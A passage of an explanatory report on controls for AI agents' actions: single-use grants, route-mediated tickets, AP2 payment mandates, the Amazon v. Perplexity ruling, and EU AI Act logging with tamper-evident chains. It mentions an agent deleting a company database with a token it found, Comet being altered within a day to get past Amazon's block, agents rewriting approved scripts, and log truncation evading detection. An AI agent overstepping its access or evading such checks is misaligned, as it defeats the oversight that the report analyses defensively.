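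If the treasurer's software copied the false account number from the invoice into the intent, the intent and payload would both contain 9026, and only the approved list would stop the payment. If a clerk had already updated the list from the same invoice, the transfer would pass every check and the thief would receive €7,500.

A change can also come after the last check. EBL-Core requires the check, the payment and the marking of the grant to happen as one indivisible step, so nothing relevant can change between them. It also assumes the payment program sends exactly what it checked, so a faulty program that took the account number from a different file would defeat the procedure.

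The check in step 8 requires both policies to be the same versions as before, and the evidence and context to have the same fingerprints. In the paper's example, the context includes the account's balance, so any other payment from the account makes the grant unusable. The agent then needs a new decision, although the people who approved the transfer may not have to approve it again. On a busy account, grants could become invalid before agents can use them.

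But this strictness would help with the forty simultaneous $450 refunds, where a policy engine might read the day's total as $0 for every request. If the context includes the day's total, the first refund changes that total and invalidates the other 39 grants. Each of those refunds then needs a new decision based on the updated total.

### Thirty-two attempts to use one grant

Wu and colleagues wrote a small Python program to test their rules on transfers. It gave the specified decision and reason in all 34 fixed cases, including malformed requests, forbidden transfers and missing evidence. It also gave the specified result in all 15 checks of what happens later, such as when someone alters a contract, changes a policy version or presents an expired grant.

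The program was also tested with simultaneous requests. In each of 100 trials, it received 32 requests to use the same grant, and exactly one resulted in a test payment. In another 100 trials, it received a request to use a grant at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no payment went through after a revocation.

A second program recomputed the decisions independently of the first. During development, the two disagreed about an empty recipient field, which one treated as malformed input and the other as a breach of the intent. The researchers resolved this by following the written format. Finding the ambiguity is a good sign for the method, since it could otherwise have reached a working product. But the same team wrote both programs, and the programs share the code that computes fingerprints, so comparing them could miss an error in that code.

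The concurrency result is limited because the grants were in one program's memory, and a lock made the program handle one request at a time. A company might keep its grants on several machines, and it doesn't control the bank's computers. If the bank's reply gets lost, no lock on the company's side can show whether the money moved. Wu and colleagues say their results show that the rules can run, but not that the program is ready for production or secure in a real deployment.

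Fatmi ran a larger test of the same kind, with 1,000,000 duplicate requests spread over 64 workers, and no action ran twice. That design uses the action's fingerprint to detect duplicates, so two genuine payments of €7,500 to Brandt Paper could look like one unless the instruction includes something that distinguishes them, such as an invoice number.

EBL-Core has the opposite problem, because each grant works only once but the rules for issuing grants don't limit how many one request can lead to. An agent that gets no reply from the bank could obtain a second grant and pay Brandt Paper twice, if the balance and policies allow it. A company could prevent this if someone thought to require evidence that the invoice is still unpaid.

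The tests cover only transfers. Wu and colleagues plan similar rules for server changes, software releases, data disclosures and commands to physical devices. For a software release, the payload would contain a fingerprint of the software itself. This would fix a weakness of ordinary approval prompts, where a person approves `python3 close_tickets.py` and the agent can then rewrite the file before the command runs.

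### The same change by five routes

Even a perfect check in the payment program can't stop an agent from logging in to the bank's website and paying there. Zhu and Wang, of the company Accentrust, designed their system for agents that have several routes to the same action. In one of their examples, an agent has permission to give someone read access to a code repository. It could do so through the sharing dialog on the screen, a typed command, an API request, a script or an MCP tool, so a check on the dialog alone would leave the other four routes open.

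Their method starts at the place where a change becomes permanent, such as the database of access rights, and works backwards to map every route to it. All of these routes should pass through a checkpoint. To test the map, a program removes the checkpoint and looks for any remaining path from an entry point to the database. If it finds one, it rejects the map. The researchers drew such a map for the 60 routes in their reference version.

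A change then takes two steps. In the *prepare* step, the system looks up the route and translates the request into a standard description with ten fields, including the person responsible, the resource, the recipient and the purpose. It checks this description against the agent's permissions and earlier actions, and records the current state of the resource. If the request passes, the system issues a ticket containing these details and the route.

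In the *commit* step, the system translates the request again instead of relying on the first translation. It checks that the route, description and agent are the same, that the permission hasn't expired, and that neither the resource nor the recorded history has changed since the ticket was issued. If someone has pointed the repository's name at a different repository in the meantime, the commit fails. If every check passes, the system makes the change and uses up the ticket in one indivisible step, and the database returns a receipt.

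If a reply is lost, the outcome is *indeterminate* rather than success or refusal, and the agent has to find out what happened before trying again. Every ticket for the same task and request also carries the same key, which the system accepts only once, so an agent that received no reply can't repeat the change with a new ticket or through another interface. EBL-Core's grants lack this protection.

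### Why a ticket belongs to one route

If the agent prepares the change in the sharing dialog and then tries to commit it with a typed command, the system cancels the ticket and makes no change. The agent has to prepare the change again for the command, even though the permissions are the same.

The ticket covers only one route because two routes to the same change may differ in detail. The dialog might give access for a week by default, while the command might give it permanently. If the ticket worked for both, an approval based on the dialog's settings would also cover the command's. Zhu and Wang require the translation to state every default that matters, so the two requests should have different descriptions. Tying the ticket to a route adds protection in case the approval depends on a detail of the route that the description omits. It also leaves a clear record when the agent switches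 routes.

The extra protection is probably small, because the system relies on the command translator when the agent prepares the command. If that translator omits the length of access, the new ticket will omit it too, and the permanent access will still go through.

### What 3,464 runs establish

Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two versions of their system, one with direct calls between programs and one with queued messages. The results matched the specification in every case:

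| Scenario | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | 480 | Went through |
| Forbidden change | 480 | Refused |
| Forbidden change by an alternative route | 384 | Refused |
| Ticket used on a different route | 96 | Ticket cancelled; change went through with a new one |
| State changed between prepare and commit | 96 | Refused |
| Request from an unlisted interface | 96 | Refused |
| Permitted steps that together disclose data | 100 | Disclosure refused |

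The researchers also calculated how simpler controls would do on the same 1,732 scenarios. A check on the screen interface alone gave the right result in 576 of them, or 33.3%. Of those, 480 were permitted changes, which a system with no checks would also have handled correctly. A single policy shared by all routes gave the right result in 83.1% of the scenarios.

Most of the improvement came from applying one policy everywhere, which is much simpler than the full design. This shared policy failed in 292 scenarios, 96 of which involved a ticket used on a different route. In those 96, the full system also made the change after issuing a new ticket, so the simpler system's failure was mainly procedural. The other 196 failures are more serious because they involved out-of-date information or a disclosure of data.

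The researchers also deliberately introduced faults. The system rejected all 24 faulty maps and all 720 faulty requests, most of which lacked one of the ten fields. Of the 168 tests of the commit step, 132 used altered or outdated requests, which the system refused before they had any effect. Another 24 repeated a completed request and produced no second change. In the remaining 12, the receipt was missing, and the system reported an indeterminate result.

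These figures are limited evidence of how the system would work in an office. The requests arrived already divided into labelled fields, so the system didn't have to interpret a free-form command or a screenshot. The scenarios with unlisted interfaces are a particularly weak test because the requests still went to the checkpoint, which refused them. In practice, the danger is that a request takes an unlisted route that bypasses the checkpoint.

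### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Online shopping needs a similar approval, but the customer, the shop and the payment companies don't share a checkpoint, so AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has them exchange signed documents called *mandates*. Google announced the protocol, usually called the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025.

Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy a coffee grinder for €140. The shop sends the agent a signed description of the finished order. The agent passes it to a *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model may control, where the customer reads the order and signs two mandates. The *checkout mandate* proves to the shop that the agent may buy these items. The *payment mandate* proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for this order, and contains the order's fingerprint. If the agent swaps the grinder for a €900 espresso machine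 after the customer signs, the fingerprints don't match and the shop must reject the order.

The customer can also approve a purchase in advance by signing *open* mandates with limits, such as a coffee grinder for at most €150. When the agent finds a grinder within those limits, it uses its own key to sign *closed* mandates for that exact order. The shop and the payment companies receive both sets of mandates and check that the order meets the limits. The open mandate works much like EBL-Core's intent, and the closed one like its final payload. But AP2 checks the purchase only against what the customer authorized, while EBL-Core also applies an organisation's policies and evidence requirements.

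AP2 has a weaker defence against reuse. An agent might show the same open mandate to two shops and buy two grinders. The specification forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, yet the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. Two unconnected shops couldn't detect the second purchase, although a payment company that saw both requests could. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits the time for reuse.

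AP2's mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute. If the customer says the agent bought the wrong model, the signed order shows what the customer saw or which limits they set. EBL-Core's contract shows why the system allowed an action, but Wu and colleagues stress that neither the contract nor the grant proves the action took place.

AP2 version 0.2 is a published specification that companies can build on, but not yet a finished standard of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on passkeys. The alliance announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had donated the protocol, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Google says in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer keeps AP2 independent of any one platform. A FIDO working group will review and develop it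 along with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework, as PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still listed AP2 as a contribution to future standards work in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the customer had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

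### Objections and replies

Each research team wrote the rules, software and tests for its own design, so the perfect scores are unsurprising. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next stage is independently written versions. They supply their program and test cases with the paper, so others can repeat the tests. Zhu and Wang say their scenarios are a complete list of the cases they defined, not a sample of real use, and that another company would have to show that its systems meet the same assumptions. They keep their software, scenarios and results private, so nobody else can confirm the figures they report.

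Both designs also depend on closing every other route to the same effect. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token it had found, and a grant system inside the company wouldn't have stopped it, because Railway's API accepted the token alone. Wu and colleagues say that complete mediation depends on the installation, and that operators should state which effects they protect, which programs can cause them and which other routes they have closed. Zhu and Wang recommend comparing the map with the receipts from each database, since neither can reveal every gap alone. If somebody discovers a new route, the company updates the map and all outstanding tickets stop working.

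These replies are reasonable for a system with a few fixed entry points, but weaker for an agent with an unrestricted terminal, which can write a new program at any time. Zhu and Wang say that such a terminal should offer only specific, predefined operations or be excluded from the guarantee. The terminal agents that did so well on ServiceNow's tasks would lose much of their flexibility if limited to predefined operations. Where possible, it is better for the receiving system to reject every request without a valid grant. Requests through an unknown route would then fail even if no one had listed that route. Companies can arrange this for their own databases, but they can't require it of every outside service.

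Somebody also has to write the rules. For one kind of transfer, EBL-Core needs a list of every field that matters, two policies, and a definition of acceptable evidence for each requirement. Zhu and Wang's design needs a translator for each of the 60 routes. Wu and colleagues reply that companies can keep their existing policy engines and connect them to EBL-Core, but somebody still has to decide who must approve a €9,000 transfer and how recent the balance has to be. Zhu and Wang concede that for any new field "the substantive work lies in constructing and reviewing those domain-specific objects". The effort makes more sense for supplier payments, which follow a pattern and can be expensive to get wrong, than for work that changes every hour.

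Even with good rules, a valid grant can authorize a mistake. Suppose the company has two suppliers called Brandt, and the program that records the intent picks the wrong one. If both are on the approved list, every check passes and the money goes to the wrong supplier, as the approved instruction specifies. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar case and say that EBL-Core can detect a later change of recipient, but not an original error unless a policy, some evidence or a corrected intent reveals it. Fatmi goes further and argues that a control like this shouldn't try to judge intent, because it would no longer produce the same result for the same inputs.

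That is a fair reason to keep the judgment of intent out of the final check, but somebody still has to judge intent. In AP2, the customer does this by reading the order on the trusted surface. In EBL-Core's transfer, the payment's approvers can do it if they see the final recipient, account and amount instead of the treasurer's original request.

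## Who may let an agent into a website: Amazon v. Perplexity

Signed mandates help only if the shop has agreed to sell to agents. Amazon has made no such agreement with Perplexity, an AI search company whose web browser, Comet, contains an agent called the Assistant. Customers can tell the Assistant to shop on Amazon through their logged-in accounts. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled for Perplexity at a preliminary stage. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how computer-access law applies to such agents.

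Fatmi's claim that control belongs outside the model doesn't settle this dispute, because the systems outside the model have several owners. Perplexity runs the model, the customer owns the computer and the account, and Amazon runs the servers, which are the last place where anyone can refuse an order.

### What Amazon receives when Comet shops

Suppose a customer asks Comet to buy the cheapest phone charger with good reviews. When the customer logged in earlier, Amazon sent the browser a *session cookie*, a string of characters that identifies the account. The browser returns the cookie with every later request, so Amazon doesn't have to ask for the password again.

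The court's description of the Assistant, which appears in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), implies roughly these steps:

1. The browser loads a page of chargers from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as to open the second charger on the list.
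4. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, which sends Amazon the next request along with the cookie.

Amazon receives much the same request whether the customer or the agent clicks. It can tell from the cookie whose account is in use, but not whether a person or a program chose the charger. Although the customer has given the agent permission, nothing in the request identifies the agent. An OAuth token could identify it, but Amazon would have to issue the token.

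In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) support Perplexity's appeal on behalf of five organisations. They stress that only the browser communicates with Amazon and that the customer's password never reaches Perplexity. This protects the password, but the Assistant doesn't need the password once the browser has the cookie.

### From a blocked browser to the appeals court

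In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that before Comet existed, Perplexity had sent agents to shop through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, which could make it hard for customers to return products. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies reached terms, but then changed course with Comet.

Amazon noticed Comet's agent in early August 2025. On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to PPC Land's account of the complaint. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September before suing. This is Amazon's version, and no court has held a trial on it.

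On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Comet's agent from password-protected Amazon accounts and required Perplexity to delete the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*. It never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

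The outcome of the appeal was hard to predict. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) describes the judges as sceptical of Perplexity at the hearing on 11 June, while Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reports that one of them feared "unintended consequences" if they upheld the order. The judges lifted the order in August. Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the appeal, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

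The case has therefore gone back to the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

### Who is accessing the site?

Amazon sued under two laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorization, and obtains information from it. Violating it is a crime, but a company that loses at least $5,000 as a result can also sue. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one.

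Amazon argues that the owner of a site decides who may enter. In its original complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". It demanded that Perplexity be open about its agent and respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in private accounts. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon added on appeal that Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for navigating the site, so the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's own.

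Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to collect people's Facebook data, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its addresses. The court compared Facebook to a bank, which can refuse entry to someone carrying a shotgun even if a customer has lent that person the key to a safe-deposit box. Judge Chesney similarly found that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization whether or not the customers had agreed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

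Perplexity replies that customers may browse and buy on Amazon and that Comet only helps them do it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon’s servers was by users". It also maintains that the CFAA doesn't prohibit access to publicly available websites. In a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), it called Amazon's legal threat bullying. Yona, in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, reports that Perplexity also claims Amazon is more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security. Amazon disputes this and says the agent would make shopping worse.

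The Ninth Circuit accepted Perplexity's main argument. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer is the one accessing Amazon, because the customer's computer makes the connection. That also distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the judges invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for using an agent. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

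This reasoning fits the wording of the law, but it depends on which computer connects to Amazon and little on which one chooses the next click. Perplexity's servers make that choice in step 3. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested another view at the June hearing, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters.

If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, the same purchase might count as Perplexity's access. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. This gives companies a reason to run agents on customers' computers, which is unhelpful to Amazon because it could probably recognise traffic from a company's data centre more easily than traffic from a customer's laptop.

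### What the courts haven't decided

A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction has to predict who will win, using the evidence available before a trial. Judge Chesney predicted that Amazon would win, but the Ninth Circuit decided that it probably wouldn't under either access law, and that the other considerations, such as the public interest, also favoured Perplexity.

The Ninth Circuit's interpretation of "access" is now precedent, but its account of how Comet works comes from a preliminary record that a trial could correct. In the amended complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers connected directly to its store, *Power Ventures* would become much harder to distinguish.

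The court also didn't decide whether a site owner's refusal outweighs a customer's permission, because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon at all. It said it wasn't creating a new legal regime for agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs). The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

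According to Constantin, Amazon's amended complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and so does its decision, around the same time, to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

This could leave customers worse off than the August ruling suggests. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be breaking its terms. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. It would be odd for Amazon to sue its own customers, but it could suspend their accounts.

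### How an agent could identify itself

Browsers already send a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the software making the request. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. The string is also easy to fake, so a password thief's program can send one that names Comet, and Comet can send one that names an ordinary browser.

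A signed request is harder to fake. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, could work for a shopping agent like this:

1. The agent's maker creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign selected details, such as the shop's address, the time and an expiry time a minute later.
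3. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature. Nobody without the private key could have produced it, and a dishonest shop can't reuse it elsewhere because it covers the first shop's address.
4. The shop applies its rules for that agent.

Each of these signals answers a different question, so a shop would want more than one:

| Sent with the request | What Amazon can learn | What remains unknown |
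|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Which account is in use | Whether a person or a program is acting |
| User-agent string | Which software the sender claims to use | Whether the claim is true |
| Signature | Whose key signed the request | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |
| Token issued to the agent | Which operations the customer delegated | Whether the agent is using them as the customer intended |

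Once Amazon can identify the agent, it can limit what the agent does as well as let it in or keep it out. It could let the agent search and fill a basket, limit it to thirty pages a minute, and ask the customer to confirm the payment in Amazon's own app. It could stop the agent from changing the password or delivery address. Amazon could also record "placed by Comet" in the order history, which would help if the customer later denied buying the charger.

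But a signature identifies only agents whose operators choose to sign their requests. A shop can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person or an agent, since most people's browsers don't sign either. Signed requests therefore help a shop trust known agents much more than they help it find hidden ones.

Comet also has a practical problem with signing keys because it runs on customers' computers. Somebody could extract a key shared by every copy and use it in another program. Perplexity's servers could produce the signatures instead, but that would involve the servers more closely in each request to Amazon, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it after the August ruling.

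### Security checks and rival agents

Amazon has good reasons to want agents to identify themselves. Online shops detect stolen accounts partly by looking for unusual behaviour, such as opening forty product pages in a minute, which an agent might do for an honest customer. A shop that treats this as theft locks that customer out, but ignoring it would help thieves. Hidden text in a product listing could also trick an agent into buying a worse product, and Amazon's records would show only that the customer bought it. If each order recorded the agent's name, Amazon could find other customers affected by the same trick.

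Amazon also says that it has to filter out AI-generated page views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity argued that its agent had done Amazon no real harm, and the Ninth Circuit wasn't persuaded that the harms Amazon described justified an injunction. Those harms may still be real, but a shop that can't distinguish agents from customers will struggle to measure them.

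The objection to compulsory identification is that Amazon would use it to exclude competitors. McSherry and colleagues argue that competition will suffer if site owners can police the tools people use to reach them. Mozilla, one of the organisations they represented, makes the Firefox browser and so has an interest in protecting browser makers. But Amazon's conduct gives the argument some support. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome. If Comet had identified itself accurately in its user-agent string, Amazon would probably have blocked it sooner.

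Amazon treats other companies' agents similarly. It asked Meta to remove the store from its Muse assistant and blocked Muse when Meta declined. It also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Some of Amazon's complaints about Muse concern security, including that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use these details without seeing them. Amazon also has a commercial objection, that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, though customers might use an agent precisely to avoid those pages.

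Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a small shop, because a restaurant that refuses an app loses some orders and the app's users eat somewhere else. But Amazon has more than 300 million customers, so an agent that can't buy there is much less useful, and a new company may find it hard to compete with Amazon's Rufus.

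Hiding hasn't reliably kept Perplexity's or Meta's agents from being blocked either. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse even though, according to Amazon, it doesn't identify itself. An update to Perplexity's Comet got past one barrier in a day, but Amazon can build another. A filter for automated browsing may also block people who don't use agents, such as those whose accessibility software clicks for them.

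The duty to identify an agent should probably be separate from a site's right to refuse it. Rules could require agents to identify themselves inside logged-in accounts, where mistakes cost money, but not on public product pages. They could also require the largest sites to accept a customer's agent unless they had a specific security reason to refuse. The Ninth Circuit had no such rules to apply, and a legislature or competition regulator would be better placed to write them. The limit on refusals would still be hard to enforce, because a site could describe almost any commercial objection as a security concern. Goldman expects site owners, who need the power to keep out attackers, to claim more of that power than they need.

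## Recording what an agent did under the EU AI Act

If Amazon could record an order as "placed by Comet", it would know that an agent had placed it, but not what the agent had seen or why it chose that charger. A company needs an audit record to answer such questions. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, requires records for some agents.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires certain AI systems to log events, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee those systems. Article 19 covers how long the *provider*, the company that develops and sells the system, must keep the logs. Article 26 covers how long the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system at work, must keep them, and lists the deployer's other duties.

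### Which agents have to keep logs

The European Commission explains in an FAQ that agents aren't a separate category under the Act, because its definitions of AI systems and models already cover them. The logging rules apply to an agent only if it counts as high-risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. It lists filtering job applications, so an agent that screens applicants is normally high-risk. An agent that refunds coffee grinders or writes software for a car rental business normally isn't, even if it holds a token that can delete the company's database, because the classification depends on the system's purpose and little on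 what its credentials allow. An estimate made while the EU was drafting the Act was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a standard format. The provider must document its assessment that the exemption applies before selling the system. A system that profiles people can't use this exemption, and ranking or rejecting applicants nearly always involves profiling.

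Dividing the work among several agents probably doesn't avoid the Act's high-risk rules either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) extend to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues expect them to influence regulators (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

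General-purpose browser agents are a harder case because their makers sell them for almost any task on the web, so screening applicants may not be part of the intended purpose. Under Article 25, an employer that turns such an agent into a screening system can become that system's provider. A small firm that writes a screening prompt for a browser agent could then have more duties than a large firm that buys a finished screening product.

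The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the employment systems that National Law Review lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* shows the same dates for the logging rule.

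Some screening agents will stay exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a product on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that product without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Agents often get new models, so companies and regulators may well disagree about whether a new model is a significant change.

### One rejected application

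Suppose a haulage firm in Ghent uses an agent to screen applications for a planner's job. Ilse, a recruiter, tells it to reject anyone with less than three years' experience. The agent opens the recruitment website in a browser, reads application 311 and clicks *Reject*. Five months later, the applicant complains that he has four years' experience.

Once the rules apply, the provider will have to build the agent to log events automatically and to let a person understand its limits, override it and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the firm's duties, which include assigning competent people to oversee the agent, monitoring it, reporting risks and incidents, and informing applicants about its use. Monitoring matters because a log is useless if nobody reads it, as with the false police tip.

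The AI Act requires a record and an overseer who can intervene (Article 14), but it doesn't require anyone to approve a rejection before the agent carries it out. EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions about people that involve no human.

*Article 19*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 sets the same minimum and qualification for the firm. That qualification could leave large gaps in the firm's records of a browser agent. The agent's screenshots may be on the provider's servers, while the recruitment website has the history of each application. If the website's owner is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent, these articles don't require it to keep anything. The firm should agree with the provider and the website's owner on what they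 will store and how quickly the firm can get a copy. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, finds that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Six months would be enough for this complaint, but a discrimination case could take longer to reach a court. Six months is the minimum, and a longer period applies if it is appropriate to the system's purpose.

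### What the record should hold

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. It lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

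The Act has no such list for recruitment, so the last column of this table is partly a matter of interpretation:

| Item | Entry for application 311 | Required by the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Person behind the request | Ilse, with her instruction and its date | Good practice |
| Agent and model version | Exact versions of both | Probably, to identify modifications |
| Input seen | The parts of the application the agent read, and the job criteria | Probably in part, to identify risks |
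| Action proposed | Click *Reject* on application 311 | Probably, to identify risks |
| Rule applied | Less than three years' experience | Good practice |
| Approval | Name and time, or "none" | Oversight is required; logging each approval is good practice |
| Resulting state | "Rejected", read from the website afterwards | Good practice |

The input is often the most useful item in the record. For example, the screenshots might show that the agent read only the first page of the CV, when the applicant's two years as an army transport planner were on the second. The reviewer would then know that the error came from the incomplete reading, not the rule. If the record contained only the action and the rule, the rejection would look correct.

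The record also needs the version of the job criteria, because the firm may have lowered the requirement to two years the day before. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) gives a similar example of a support agent that follows its instructions perfectly but consults an outdated policy. The paper recommends recording the identity of the user or agent, the version of each source, and the reason for allowing or refusing access to it. It also warns that companies often monitor model logs, tool logs and business results separately, which makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. Putting one request number on all seven items would let the reviewer match them.

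An approval entry should record more than the reviewer's name. IAPP points out that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. The firm needs to show who reviewed the agent's work, what that person could decide, what should have prompted them to intervene and where they could take a problem. If Ilse could see the agent's rejections but had no permission to reverse them, her name in the approval field would be misleading.

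### Chaining the records together

The reviewer also has to know whether anyone changed the record after the complaint arrived. Article 12 doesn't require protection against this, but a *tamper-evident* log makes many changes detectable. Each record gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

H is the function that computes a fingerprint, record(i) is the *i*-th record, and h(i) is its fingerprint. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Here are three records with short, invented fingerprints and a starting value of 0000:

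| i | Record | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened application 311 | H(0000, record 1) = 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent proposed rejection for lack of experience | H(7c1e, record 2) = b409 |
| 3 | Agent clicked *Reject* without approval | H(b409, record 3) = 52fa |

Suppose a manager changes the reason in record 2 to "no driving licence". The fingerprint of the new text is e83d, which doesn't match the stored b409. If the manager replaces b409 with e83d, record 3 no longer matches, because its fingerprint depended on b409. But the manager can recompute that fingerprint too, and the whole chain will then look valid. Only someone with an independent copy of the old final fingerprint, 52fa, can detect the change, so the firm should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone who can't edit the log.

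Deleting the newest records is even easier. Without record 3, the first two still form a valid chain. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested this with a system that logs permission decisions for Claude Code and Codex. The log had 600 entries, and an outside party held a fingerprint of the first 400. The fingerprint revealed the deletion when Zhou cut the log to 350 entries, but a cut to 550 went undetected because the fingerprint didn't cover any of the missing entries.

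A chain also can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, or show that a record was true when the software wrote it.

### A signed decision and a real effect

Before Claude Code or Codex runs a tool, CATP checks the proposed action against a policy and saves the action, the policy's fingerprint and the decision. This is stricter than ordinary logging because CATP gives permission only after it saves the record, and blocks the action if it can't save it. CATP can later issue a *receipt* with a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a secret key signed the receipt's exact text.

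Zhou found three ways in which a valid signature can still mislead a reviewer.

**A signed receipt can contradict the log.** Zhou used a valid key to sign receipts that each misstated one detail. CATP's verifier accepted five of them, in which the decision, tool, reason, rule or time differed from the log entry, because it checked the signature without comparing those details. After Zhou added the comparisons, it rejected all five. A faulty or malicious signing program could produce such receipts, though an outsider without the key could not.

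**The record can lose information before anyone signs it.** A command can pass `a b` to a program as one piece of text, or `a` and `b` as two. In Zhou's example, the first prints "a b" and the second prints "ab". CATP's adapter for Codex joins the pieces with spaces, so both commands produce the same record and the same fingerprint. Nobody checking the record later can tell which one the agent requested. Zhou used artificial inputs and didn't show that this happens in ordinary use of Codex.

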